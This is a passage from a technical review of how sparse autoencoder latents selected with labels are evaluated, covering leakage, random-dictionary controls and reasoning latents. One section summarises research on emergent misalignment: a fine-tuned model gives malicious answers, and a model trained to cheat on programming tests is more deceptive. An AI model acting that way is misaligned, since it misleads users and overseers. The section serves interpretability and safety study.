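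The bit-counting argument weakens as more latents are selected. Specifying a choice of 16 latents takes more bits than the labels on 144 texts can supply, so the count no longer limits how closely the selection can fit those labels. A logistic regression on the 16 latents also adds 16 weights and an offset. Even a choice that takes few bits can have a large effect on accuracy, as the gain from choosing latents with labels in AxBench shows. The count limits how much of a selected score can be due to luck, but calling the method "unsupervised" can still leave out a large effect of the labels.

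### Selection on the test data in other sciences

Geneticists faced the same problem when they began measuring thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. They often estimated a classifier's error by cross-validation, which splits the data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been left out once. Many first chose their genes using all the patients, then cross-validated only the classifier.

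Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured the effect on 62 colon tissue samples with 2,000 genes each. When they chose three genes using all the samples, leave-one-out cross-validation gave an error rate of 6.5%. When they repeated the gene selection in each round without the left-out samples, the error rate settled at about 15%. On a leukaemia dataset, the corresponding rates were zero and about 5%.

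They then shuffled the tumour and normal labels at random, so the genes held no information about them. With a different selection method, cross-validation after selection still gave an error near zero with 128 genes and below 10% with only eight. Selecting genes inside each round gave the correct error, 40% to 45%. The bit count may explain why the first procedure failed so badly. Naming 128 of 2,000 genes takes about 680 bits and naming eight takes about 72, while the labels for 62 samples contain at most 62 bits.

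Neuroscientists call the mistake circular analysis or double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, demonstrated it with brain scans of people judging either whether a pictured object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the scans to select voxels (small blocks of brain tissue) that responded differently between conditions, then split the scans into a training half and a test half. A classifier appeared to identify both the object's category and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers. When they selected voxels using independent data, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and the judgement task, and to about 75% for object category, which was a real effect.

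A reader who checked only the classifier would have found no fault in the split into training and test halves. An SAE study could make the same error by ranking latents on a whole dataset before splitting it to train a probe. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that selection is a special case of weighting in which each weight is 0 or 1, so it can overfit just as training can.

Selecting for one comparison can also bias a related one. One simulation selected voxels that were more active in condition A than in condition D, then used the same data to compare A with B, although A and B activated the region equally. The test reported a significant difference in 20 of 100 runs, compared with about five for a valid test. Ranking latents by how well they separate harmful requests from harmless ones could likewise distort a later comparison of two kinds of harmful request on the same texts.

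Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 42% contained at least one such analysis, and another 14% gave too little detail to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues noted that some distortions may have been small or irrelevant to the main claim, so they did not conclude that all these papers were wrong. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, uses "circular" for a fault closer to hidden supervision, in which researchers present existing knowledge as a new discovery, and estimates that it has affected more than three thousand studies in a decade.

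### Two effects of labels in one dataset

A recent study of Parkinson's disease shows both the legitimate benefit of labels and the inflation from leakage. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, 2026) analysed 22,277 measurements of gene activity in the blood of 59 people, 40 of them patients. They selected 50 measurements in different ways and trained two kinds of classifier, an elastic net (a penalised logistic regression) and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees). The table gives the classifiers' cross-validated AUROC.

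| How they chose the 50 measurements | Elastic net | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Highest variance, within each training fold | 0.518 | 0.497 |
| Largest difference between patients and controls, within each training fold | 0.711 | 0.747 |
| Largest difference between patients and controls, on everyone | 0.998 | 0.963 |

The increase in accuracy from the first row to the second is real, but it comes from using labels. A paper that called the second row unsupervised would therefore have hidden supervision. The increase from the second row to the third is leakage, and none of it would appear on new patients.

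Datta and Miranda Soberanis also ran the variance filter on the full cohort and found no inflation, with an AUROC of 0.502. This is expected, since a filter that does not use the labels cannot fit their chance features. But their experiment is a weak test of it. The elastic net performed at chance whether or not the filter was run on the full cohort, and in a fit to the full dataset with 1,000 measurements, its penalty shrank every coefficient to zero. A classifier with all-zero coefficients makes the same predictions whichever measurements are selected, so its AUROC cannot show whether the selection was biased.

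The benefit of labels also depended on the number of measurements. A random forest given the 1,000 highest-variance measurements scored 0.844, higher than with the 50 selected using labels, so label-based selection was not essential for that classifier.

### When the dictionary is partly random

Testing on fresh data can reveal that a latent matched the labels only by luck. But a search can also succeed by chance in a way this test won't detect, because a large enough set of random directions will include some that really do separate the classes, even on new texts.

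A rough calculation shows how a search can find a predictive latent by chance. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given concept direction, where 1 is perfect alignment. The best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09. Suppose two classes differ by ten standard deviations along the concept direction, with equal noise in every direction. They then differ by about 0.9 standard deviations along the best random direction, which is enough for an accuracy of about 67%. A label-guided search could find that direction, and its accuracy would hold on new texts, even though it was not learned from data.

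In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much standard SAE scores depend on a learned dictionary. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three baselines that each kept part of the SAE at or near random values. The SAEs and baselines used the same training text and settings. This kind of comparison is called a random-dictionary control.

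- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Training still sets the encoder, so the SAE learns when each latent should fire.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts from random directions, and training may move each one as long as its cosine with its starting point stays at 0.8 or above. The encoder trains freely.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights, so a random projection governs which texts activate each latent. Training sets the firing threshold and the decoder.

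In the main results, the baselines score 0.69 on sparse probing against 0.72 for trained SAEs, 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Sparse probing is the SAEBench measure, here with one latent per concept, selected using labels, and guessing scores 0.5. For interpretability, one language model describes each of 200 randomly chosen latents and another uses the description to predict where the latent fires. Causal editing is the RAVEL test described earlier. It trains a mask to choose which latent values to swap between two examples, so, like sparse probing, it involves a search guided by known answers.

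The headline result combines the best baseline for each test. The next table shows the individual results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, at an L0 of 160. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
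| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE throughout. The frozen decoder came close on probing but fell far behind on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. The trained SAE's advantage grew when the probe could use five latents.

The baselines are only partly random. Probing uses only whether and how strongly latents fire, which depends on the encoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that decoder geometry does not govern whether a latent fires. The frozen decoder's score of 0.692 therefore comes from a trained encoder. Its random directions also had the same covariance as real activations, which gave them some information about the model. With directions drawn uniformly from the sphere, the score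 was 0.669. The frozen encoder is the closest test of random detectors, and its score of 0.638 recovers over 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance.

The soft-frozen decoder has even more room to learn. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which allows a rotation of 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature direction has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting point, and infer that the baseline succeeds through very small adjustments. But partial alignment of up to 0.6 could explain much of the editing score. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still permits a cosine of 0.31 with the feature, the editing score fell only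 from 0.728 to 0.681. With no movement allowed, it was 0.562 for directions drawn in the same way, so the small permitted changes seem to affect the score a great deal.

Training also helped more often than the headline result suggests. Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs were significantly better than baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds per SAE, the other 19 comparisons are not good evidence that trained SAEs and baselines perform equally well. At layer 19 of Gemma, the gap between the trained SAE and the best baseline on single-latent probing was 0.048 for BatchTopK SAEs and 0.077 for JumpReLU SAEs.

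In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, three of four SAE designs reconstructed 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. So good reconstruction isn't enough to show that an SAE has found the right features, either.

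An earlier abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The later version concludes, more cautiously, that current metrics cannot establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and describes this as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. The evidence supports the later wording. So when a latent is found using labels, a good probing score alone can't be attributed to the learned dictionary, because the same search on a partly random dictionary produces most of that score.

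### Responses and related controls

Chanin comes closest to replying to Korznikov and colleagues, calling their work complementary in an audit of SAE benchmarks. Korznikov and colleagues used the original five-dataset version of sparse probing. Chanin estimates that the smallest reliable difference on this version is 0.035, so the 0.03 gap in their headline comparison could be noise. The less noisy 113-dataset version would test random dictionaries much more precisely.

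Chanin's results also show that sparse probing can rank dictionaries correctly on average and still give a mediocre one a high score. Across 35 SAEs trained on artificial activations, single-latent probing scores for features that the SAEs were expected to learn had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the dictionaries matched the true directions. For other features, the correlation was 0.01. With 16 latents, the scores saturated. Almost every SAE exceeded 0.99 accuracy on single features, although the match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

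An earlier control randomised the language model instead of the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on models with random weights and found automated interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. The random models had learned nothing from text, so the scores must partly reflect structure in the text itself. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares SAEs from different seeds with random dictionaries. When training compute was limited, SAEs could look fully trained when judged by reconstruction, while the similarity between their directions across seeds was within 1.5% of the random level.

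Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, have since used the frozen decoder as a routine baseline. Their SAEs decompose vectors that summarise satellite data for each ten-metre patch of land. In one of their two sets of vectors, 88% of SAE features aligned with at most one of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, while the median coordinate of the original vectors aligned with 12. The SAE with a frozen random decoder had the same property, so this is not strong evidence that training separated the concepts, and they attribute it to sparsity. Learning the dictionary did improve reconstruction, leaving an eighth as much variance unexplained as the frozen decoder did.

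## What does a latent selected with labels show about the model?

A latent can respond to something other than the concept it is named after, even if it scores well on new texts and comes from an SAE that clearly beats a random dictionary. How much this matters depends on whether a paper claims that the latent predicts the label, that it represents the concept, or that the method discovered the concept. Selection with labels affects each claim differently.

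| Claim | Effect of selecting with labels | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The latent predicts the label | The search picks the latent for exactly this property | A score on texts that played no part in the search |
| The latent represents the concept | The search cannot separate the concept from whatever accompanies it in the contrast set | Texts with the concept but not its usual companions, and the reverse |
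| The method discovered the concept | If the labels marked the concept itself, the researcher already had it. If they marked something else, such as an outcome, discovery remains possible | A test of the concept on new data, or an intervention on the model |

When a word is correlated with the labels, the search can select a latent that detects the word instead of the labelled concept. Suppose "wait" appears in 90% of texts that contain reasoning and 5% of those that don't. One latent fires exactly when "wait" appears. Another responds to reasoning itself, but fires on only 80% of the reasoning texts and on 5% of the others. Their AUROCs are 0.925 and 0.875, so the search picks the latent for "wait". A held-out test set from the same sources would favour the same latent, and more labelled texts would only make the search more likely to pick it.

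### Latents for reasoning

Researchers looking for reasoning inside language models often compare texts that work through a problem step by step with texts that do not. They then interpret the latents whose activations differ most between the two as reasoning features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested such latents further in 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, covering six open-weight models.

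The reasoning texts came from two datasets, one of hard mathematics problems with worked solutions and one of general questions with written-out reasoning. The other texts came from the Pile. Ma and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and took each latent's highest value in each text. They ranked latents by Cohen's $d$, the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation:

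$$d_j = \frac{\bar{a}_j^{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_j^{\text{other}}}{s_j}$$

They kept the top 100 latents in each configuration. On the three main models, their average $d$ ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, which is medium to large by the usual conventions. Ranking by AUROC or by firing frequency gave similar results.

Ma and colleagues first tested whether a few words were enough to activate a latent. For each latent, they found the tokens and short phrases on which it activated most strongly in the reasoning texts, and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They did this in several ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or adding them with the words that usually precede them. Depending on the configuration, between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active.

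That range includes latents whose activation rose by as little as 0.2 standard deviations under the most effective kind of insertion. In the 14 configurations on the main models, the share with a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations was between 23% and 66%. Single words and short phrases therefore strongly affect many of these latents, but the higher figures do not measure the share of latents that detect only words.

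The second test used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to attack the latents that had barely responded to inserted tokens. There were 364 of these in the 14 main configurations, and Ma and colleagues tested 248, with at most 20 from any configuration. Gemini saw a latent's top tokens and some of the texts that activated it, and proposed what it might be detecting. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

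- Texts without reasoning that contained the suspected pattern. These counted if the latent reached at least half of its highest value on the original reasoning samples.
- Paraphrases of reasoning texts that kept the meaning but changed the wording. These counted if the latent stayed below 5% of that value.

The attack ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three successes of each kind. Gemini then used all the evidence to classify each latent. It classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning latents, and 236 as confounds with high confidence. Many of the latents activated on phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

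This test is demanding, because a latent could be right about nearly all natural text and still fail after ten rounds of deliberate attack. The result shows that these latents do not track reasoning robustly, though they may still carry some information about it. Running the same attack on latents for a simpler concept, such as French text, would help show how often a good latent passes. The contrast set may also have made failure more likely, because worked mathematics differs from general web text in subject and layout as well as in reasoning. A study that compared long and short answers to the same questions would have fewer differences unrelated to reasoning.

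Another problem is that the labels describe the text, while the claim is about the model's own reasoning. A model can read a worked solution without solving the problem, so even a latent that fired on every such text might only be detecting a kind of writing.

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with the top three latents from one configuration. Accuracy on competition mathematics problems was 26.7% without steering, and 26.7%, 20% and 10% with it. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. Ma and colleagues call the changes minimal in their abstract, but the largest is a drop of 24 points. Two of the steered GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steering probably disrupted the model's answers in general. They don't rely on this experiment, because they consider steering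 a poor test of what a latent represents. Steering with a latent for "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and then reconsider its answer, even if the latent carried no information about reasoning.

### Why a sparse code may keep the cue

Ma and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. They model the activation on a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that stays the same from text to text, such as "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. The variation is random and spread evenly over many directions. They assume a perfect dictionary, with a latent for every direction, so any loss must come from the sparsity penalty.

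With such a dictionary, the penalty moves every latent's value towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and values smaller than that become zero. The cue loses only a little because all its strength is in one latent, while the variation loses most of its strength because it is divided into small amounts across many latents. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the variation covers 100 directions, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The cue's latent drops from 1 to 0.8. The other latents typically have values of about 0.1, half the amount the penalty removes, so only about 1% of the variation's squared length survives. With 400 directions, almost none of it survives. Ma and colleagues prove that the surviving share shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows, with a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest latents.

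The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the variation has no structure. If reasoning consists partly of recurring steps, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach, a sparse code could keep a latent for each. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments and acknowledge that it describes an idealised decoding step, not the training of a real SAE.

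They also note what the experiments do not rule out. Some latents may respond to both a cue and the reasoning that goes with it. Information about reasoning may be spread over many latents, or the model may represent it in a way that no single direction captures. They recommend treating a difference between labelled classes as a hypothesis about a latent, then trying to refute it with inserted cues and paraphrases.

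### Using selected latents to debug a dataset

A latent that follows a cue is better evidence about the dataset than about the model, and sometimes that is what a researcher needs. For example, Smith and colleagues learned from the question-mark latent described earlier that only their harmless requests contained questions. They also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets.

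Ranking latents with labels suits this purpose because the researcher wants to know everything that separates the classes, whether or not it relates to harm, and nobody has to label the texts for question marks or brackets beforehand. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand. They also point out that the SAE can come from a different model than the one under study. Someone preparing data for a probe on a larger model could first check the data with the public SAEs for Gemma 2.

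Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The probes read only the last token, so this cue could have had a large effect on the scores. In another dataset, a latent for strings of numbers identified headlines from the Obama presidency with an AUROC of 0.782, a link the researchers regard as spurious.

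They then checked whether they had needed the SAE. They ran a logistic regression probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile and found that it, too, responded most strongly to punctuation. This shows that a simpler tool could have exposed the fault, but it is weaker evidence that it would have, because they already knew what to look for. They also grant SAEs two advantages. Descriptions of many public latents are already available on Neuronpedia, and a probe gives only one direction, which may blend several cues, whereas latents can show them separately. Separating cues would matter for data like that of Smith and colleagues, which had more than one formatting fault.

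### Labelled outcomes and unlabelled explanations

Searching for faults in a dataset is one case of a more general use of labels, in which the labels mark an outcome and the researcher wants to know what explains it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue for this use of SAEs in *Position*, and contrast it with tasks such as probing and steering, in which the researcher names the concept at the start. They argue that the well-known negative results come from those tasks, and that SAEs work best when the concept is what the researcher is trying to find. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it as the answer, even if the idea itself is familiar. An editor, for example, knows what surprise is but may not know that it attracts clicks.

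Their main example is HypotheSAEs, a method from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. The same five people wrote both papers. HypotheSAEs starts from texts that each have a known outcome, such as how often readers clicked on a headline, and proceeds in three steps:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the texts, without using the outcomes. An embedding is one vector that summarises a whole text.
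2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty strong enough to leave only the desired number of latents, usually 20.
3. Have a language model, GPT-4o, compare texts on which each chosen latent is more and less active, and describe the difference in words.

Movva and colleagues call the first step unsupervised and the second supervised, so the method does not hide its supervision. Its proposed concepts for headlines include surprise, videos and environmental issues, although nobody labels the texts for these.

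In the test, a second language model reads texts that played no part in the earlier steps and marks whether each proposed concept is present, without using the latents. Movva and colleagues then check whether these marks predict the outcome, using a stricter significance threshold because they test 20 concepts at once. They applied the test to clicks on headlines, star ratings in restaurant reviews and the party of speakers in the US Congress. Of 60 proposed concepts, 45 passed, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for the three alternative methods.

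The methods had the same labels in only part of that comparison. To limit costs, Movva and colleagues gave two of the alternatives at most 20,000 training texts, while HypotheSAEs used 200,000 restaurant reviews and 114,000 speeches. On the headlines, where all the methods had the full training set, HypotheSAEs still found 15 significant concepts, while the others found 5, 3 and 1.

They also give a theoretical reason why a latent that predicts the outcome should lead to a concept that does. Let $Z$ indicate whether the latent fires, $\hat{Z}$ whether the described concept is present, and $S$ the difference in average outcome between texts with and without either one. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

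$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \;\le\; \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\, \Pr[Z=0])}$$

where precision and recall measure how well the latent and the concept coincide. If both are 0.9, and the latent and the concept are each absent from 95% of texts, the two differences can be at most about 0.105 apart. That is a loose guarantee for headlines, where the significant concepts had differences of only 0.09 to 0.26. The direct test on new texts is therefore the more important evidence.

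Movva and colleagues tested whether the concepts were new by comparing them with earlier findings on the same data. A list of 300 phrases from a well-known study of congressional speech predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant concepts from a larger run of HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 still helped to predict party after controlling for the phrases. For headlines, all 15 significant concepts remained significant after controlling for five hypotheses from an earlier study that used language models. Each headline concept is a weak predictor on its own, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58, but a social scientist may find several distinct leads more useful than one accurate classifier.

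Peng and colleagues explain why an unreliable latent does less harm in hypothesis generation than in detection. If a latent for surprise misses half of the surprising headlines, a detector built on it will miss them too. A researcher generating hypotheses needs the latent only to get the idea of surprise, and can then have people or a language model mark every headline for it. Peng and colleagues accept that some researchers will still consider detection and steering more important problems.

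Confounds remain possible even after such a test. Suppose headlines about animals attract more clicks and also tend to mention videos. "Mentions a video" may then predict clicks on new headlines without being the reason for them. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by including other variables in the second step, which selects the latents. It points out that any statistical model can make the selection, so a researcher can choose latents that predict the outcome after accounting for known differences, such as topic or period. This only helps with confounds that the researcher thinks to include.

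These results concern texts and readers, not the inside of a language model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes closer, using SAE latents to suggest how the responses of different models differ. The label is which model wrote each response, so collecting it takes no extra work. One proposed difference was that Grok-4 asks users for more context or detail, and in a check its responses did this 45.6 percentage points more often than GPT-5's. This finding is about behaviour, and it would hold even if the latent that suggested it were a poor detector.

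Claims about a model's internal workings need more evidence than a latent that marks certain texts. Peng and colleagues cite work at Anthropic on a model writing a rhyming couplet. After the first line, which ended in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active. This suggested that the model had planned the end of the second line, and the researchers tested that idea by intervening on the model.

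### Latents behind emergent misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) combined labelled outcomes with interventions to study what changes inside a model when it becomes emergently misaligned. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow fault, such as insecure code or bad car-maintenance advice, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations of the base version of GPT-4o, before any of this fine-tuning.

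Wang and colleagues used labels at two points in their search. They first ran 44 prompts, chosen because they can bring out misaligned answers, through GPT-4o and nine versions of it trained on incorrect data. They ranked latents by how much their average activation rose after training and kept the top 1,000. Next they steered the original GPT-4o with each of these latents, had another model grade the answers for misalignment, and kept the ten with the strongest effect. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

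These latents suggested concepts that nobody had labelled any text for. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, ranked tenth by rise in activation. It fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several other latents respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned such characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens them because they make bad advice more likely. A researcher training a probe on good and bad answers would have had no particular reason to think of sarcasm.

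The evidence that these latents affect misalignment is strong. Steering towards the toxic persona made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The first effect is probably somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues used the same prompts to choose the latents and to measure their effects. The second is a more independent check because it used different models. The toxic persona latent's activation also contained information that the original labels did not. It rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was incorrect, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. It was also higher in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others.

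The name "toxic persona" is less certain than the latent's effect on misalignment. The name is based on reading the texts that activate the latent most strongly, and an attack like that of Ma and colleagues might find texts that activate it without any such character. An SAE also wasn't necessary to find a direction that controls misalignment. Wang and colleagues cite concurrent work by Soligo and colleagues, who took the difference in means between aligned and misaligned answers and could use it both to cause and to reduce misalignment. The SAE was therefore useful mainly for suggesting an explanation, though Wang and colleagues report that it also helped them make progress faster than simpler methods did.

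Wang and colleagues tested how much the search depended on the misalignment prompts by repeating the first step with only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. This version needed no examples of the broader misbehaviour. However, Wang and colleagues already knew which latents mattered, and someone who didn't would have had to read through the list and recognise them. The steering step still needed a grader that could recognise misalignment.

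They describe their case as relatively easy because they knew about the misbehaviour in advance, a model could grade it reliably, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow enough that misalignment was likely to be one of the largest changes. For behaviour that nobody has identified beforehand, they cite an auditing exercise in which several teams searched a model for a hidden problem. Some teams used SAEs to find it and trace it to the training data.

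## Which choices can be made without labels?

A researcher looking for concepts that nobody has labelled still has to choose an SAE, a sparsity, a latent and a steering strength. Several criteria for these choices need only the SAE, the model and unlabelled text. How well they work varies, and researchers have usually checked or adjusted them against labelled scores first.

### Reconstruction error

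Comparing SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0 can favour a wrong dictionary over a correct one. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. They trained an SAE with an L0 of 5 and compared it with one that had the correct feature directions and the same L0. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the correct one. Its error was lower because it blended features that tend to occur together, so each active latent also captured part of the features that the L0 limit left out. The paper also proves that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it.

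Reconstruction is also a poor guide to steering in real language models. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and found that those explaining more variance were slightly worse for steering, with a rank correlation of −0.20. Differences in sparsity may explain some of this correlation, because L0 ranged from about 50 to 820 and denser SAEs generally reconstruct better.

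### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE that describes activations in the fewest bits at a fixed reconstruction error. For each token, the description has to name the active latents and give their values. With $D$ latents in the dictionary and $B$ bits per value, its length is at most about

$$\mathrm{DL} \approx L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

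This replaces the joint choice of width and L0. A wider dictionary usually needs fewer active latents for the same error, but identifying each one takes more bits. For a public GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 raw coordinates at the same precision takes 5,376. An extremely wide dictionary, with one entry for every possible 128-token text, would need only one active latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues put this at 13,993 bits, but they multiply the bits for the latent's value by the bits for identifying it, when the formula adds them. The correct figure is about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the ordinary SAE needs, but by a much smaller margin.

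Description length can also penalise unnecessary splitting of features. Suppose two independent features each occur on 10% of tokens. An SAE could give each its own latent, or add a third latent for tokens where both occur and reserve the first two for tokens with only one. The third latent lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19, so a sparsity penalty favours it. But if each latent is coded separately as on or off, the description grows from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token. If the two features instead occur together on 9% of tokens, the third latent shortens the description from 0.938 to 0.598 bits per token.

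There is little evidence that choosing the SAE with the shortest description picks a good one. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared ones with equal reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes. The latents of denser SAEs looked like small fragments, and those of sparser SAEs looked like whole digits copied from the data. The researchers judged the latents by eye, on images where people know what a sensible part looks like. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also object that the method can't set L0 for a given width, because SAEs of the same width but different L0 don't reconstruct equally well.

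### Overlap between decoder directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own criterion is meant for setting L0. If an SAE blends features, many of its decoder directions will share components, so they should be less close to right angles. For a dictionary of $m$ directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$, they compute the average absolute cosine over all pairs:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

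If five features are at right angles and each has its own latent, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is zero. If four of the latents each pick up 0.2 of the fifth feature, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises to about 0.10. It rises just as much if they pick up −0.2, which happens when the features tend to exclude each other.

To use the criterion, a researcher trains SAEs at a range of L0 values and looks for the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$. On the artificial activations, the minimum fell at the true L0 of 11. Llama 3.2 1B also had a clear minimum, at an L0 of around 200, where probing on more than 100 labelled tasks worked best. The curve for layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B was less helpful because it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, with its lowest point somewhere in that range. Below that range it rose sharply, and probing worked best at the "elbow", just above the L0 where the rise began.

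Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore consider the criterion better at ruling out an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best value. They recommend using it alongside labelled probing where possible, and think it is most useful in fields such as biology and chemistry, where labelled benchmarks may not exist. There may also be no single best L0, since at an L0 of 750 some latents in Gemma seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

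They conclude that most public SAEs have too many blended features because their L0 is too low, often below 100, and suspect that this explains some of the disappointing steering results. Jørgensen and Hansen steered successfully with an L0 of about 10, which counts against that explanation.

### Agreement between training runs

Another approach is to train the SAE more than once and keep the latents that reappear. This could help to choose a design, or to decide which latents in one SAE to take seriously. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to identify these shared latents. An algorithm pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give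 it the same partner and both cosines exceed 0.7.

They used this to compare SAEs trained on different amounts of data, not with different seeds. The table compares BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens.

| Training tokens | Both pairings agree | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

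Reconstruction and single-latent probing scores were already close to the reference at the smaller budgets, so agreement measures something that these scores do not. A researcher who wants to treat individual latents as discoveries probably needs much more data than one who only wants good benchmark scores. Agreement between runs with different seeds may be lower than these figures. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latents have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights.

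High agreement between runs doesn't prove that a latent is meaningful, since the runs can have the same flaw. For example, if every run has too low an L0, they may all blend the same correlated features. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because the runs may represent the same content with different directions. Ghosh and colleagues cite work in which the latents that changed between seeds carried little predictive information and lay in subspaces that did reappear.

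### Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking

Disentanglement research has the most fully tested criterion based on agreement. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, start from the idea that models which separate the true factors will resemble each other, while models that mix them will each do so differently. Earlier theory supports this for the family of models they studied. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), works as follows:

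1. Train models with several settings and many seeds per setting.
2. Pair each model with others that have the same settings but different seeds.
3. Score how closely the coordinates of each pair correspond.
4. Give each model the median of its pair scores.

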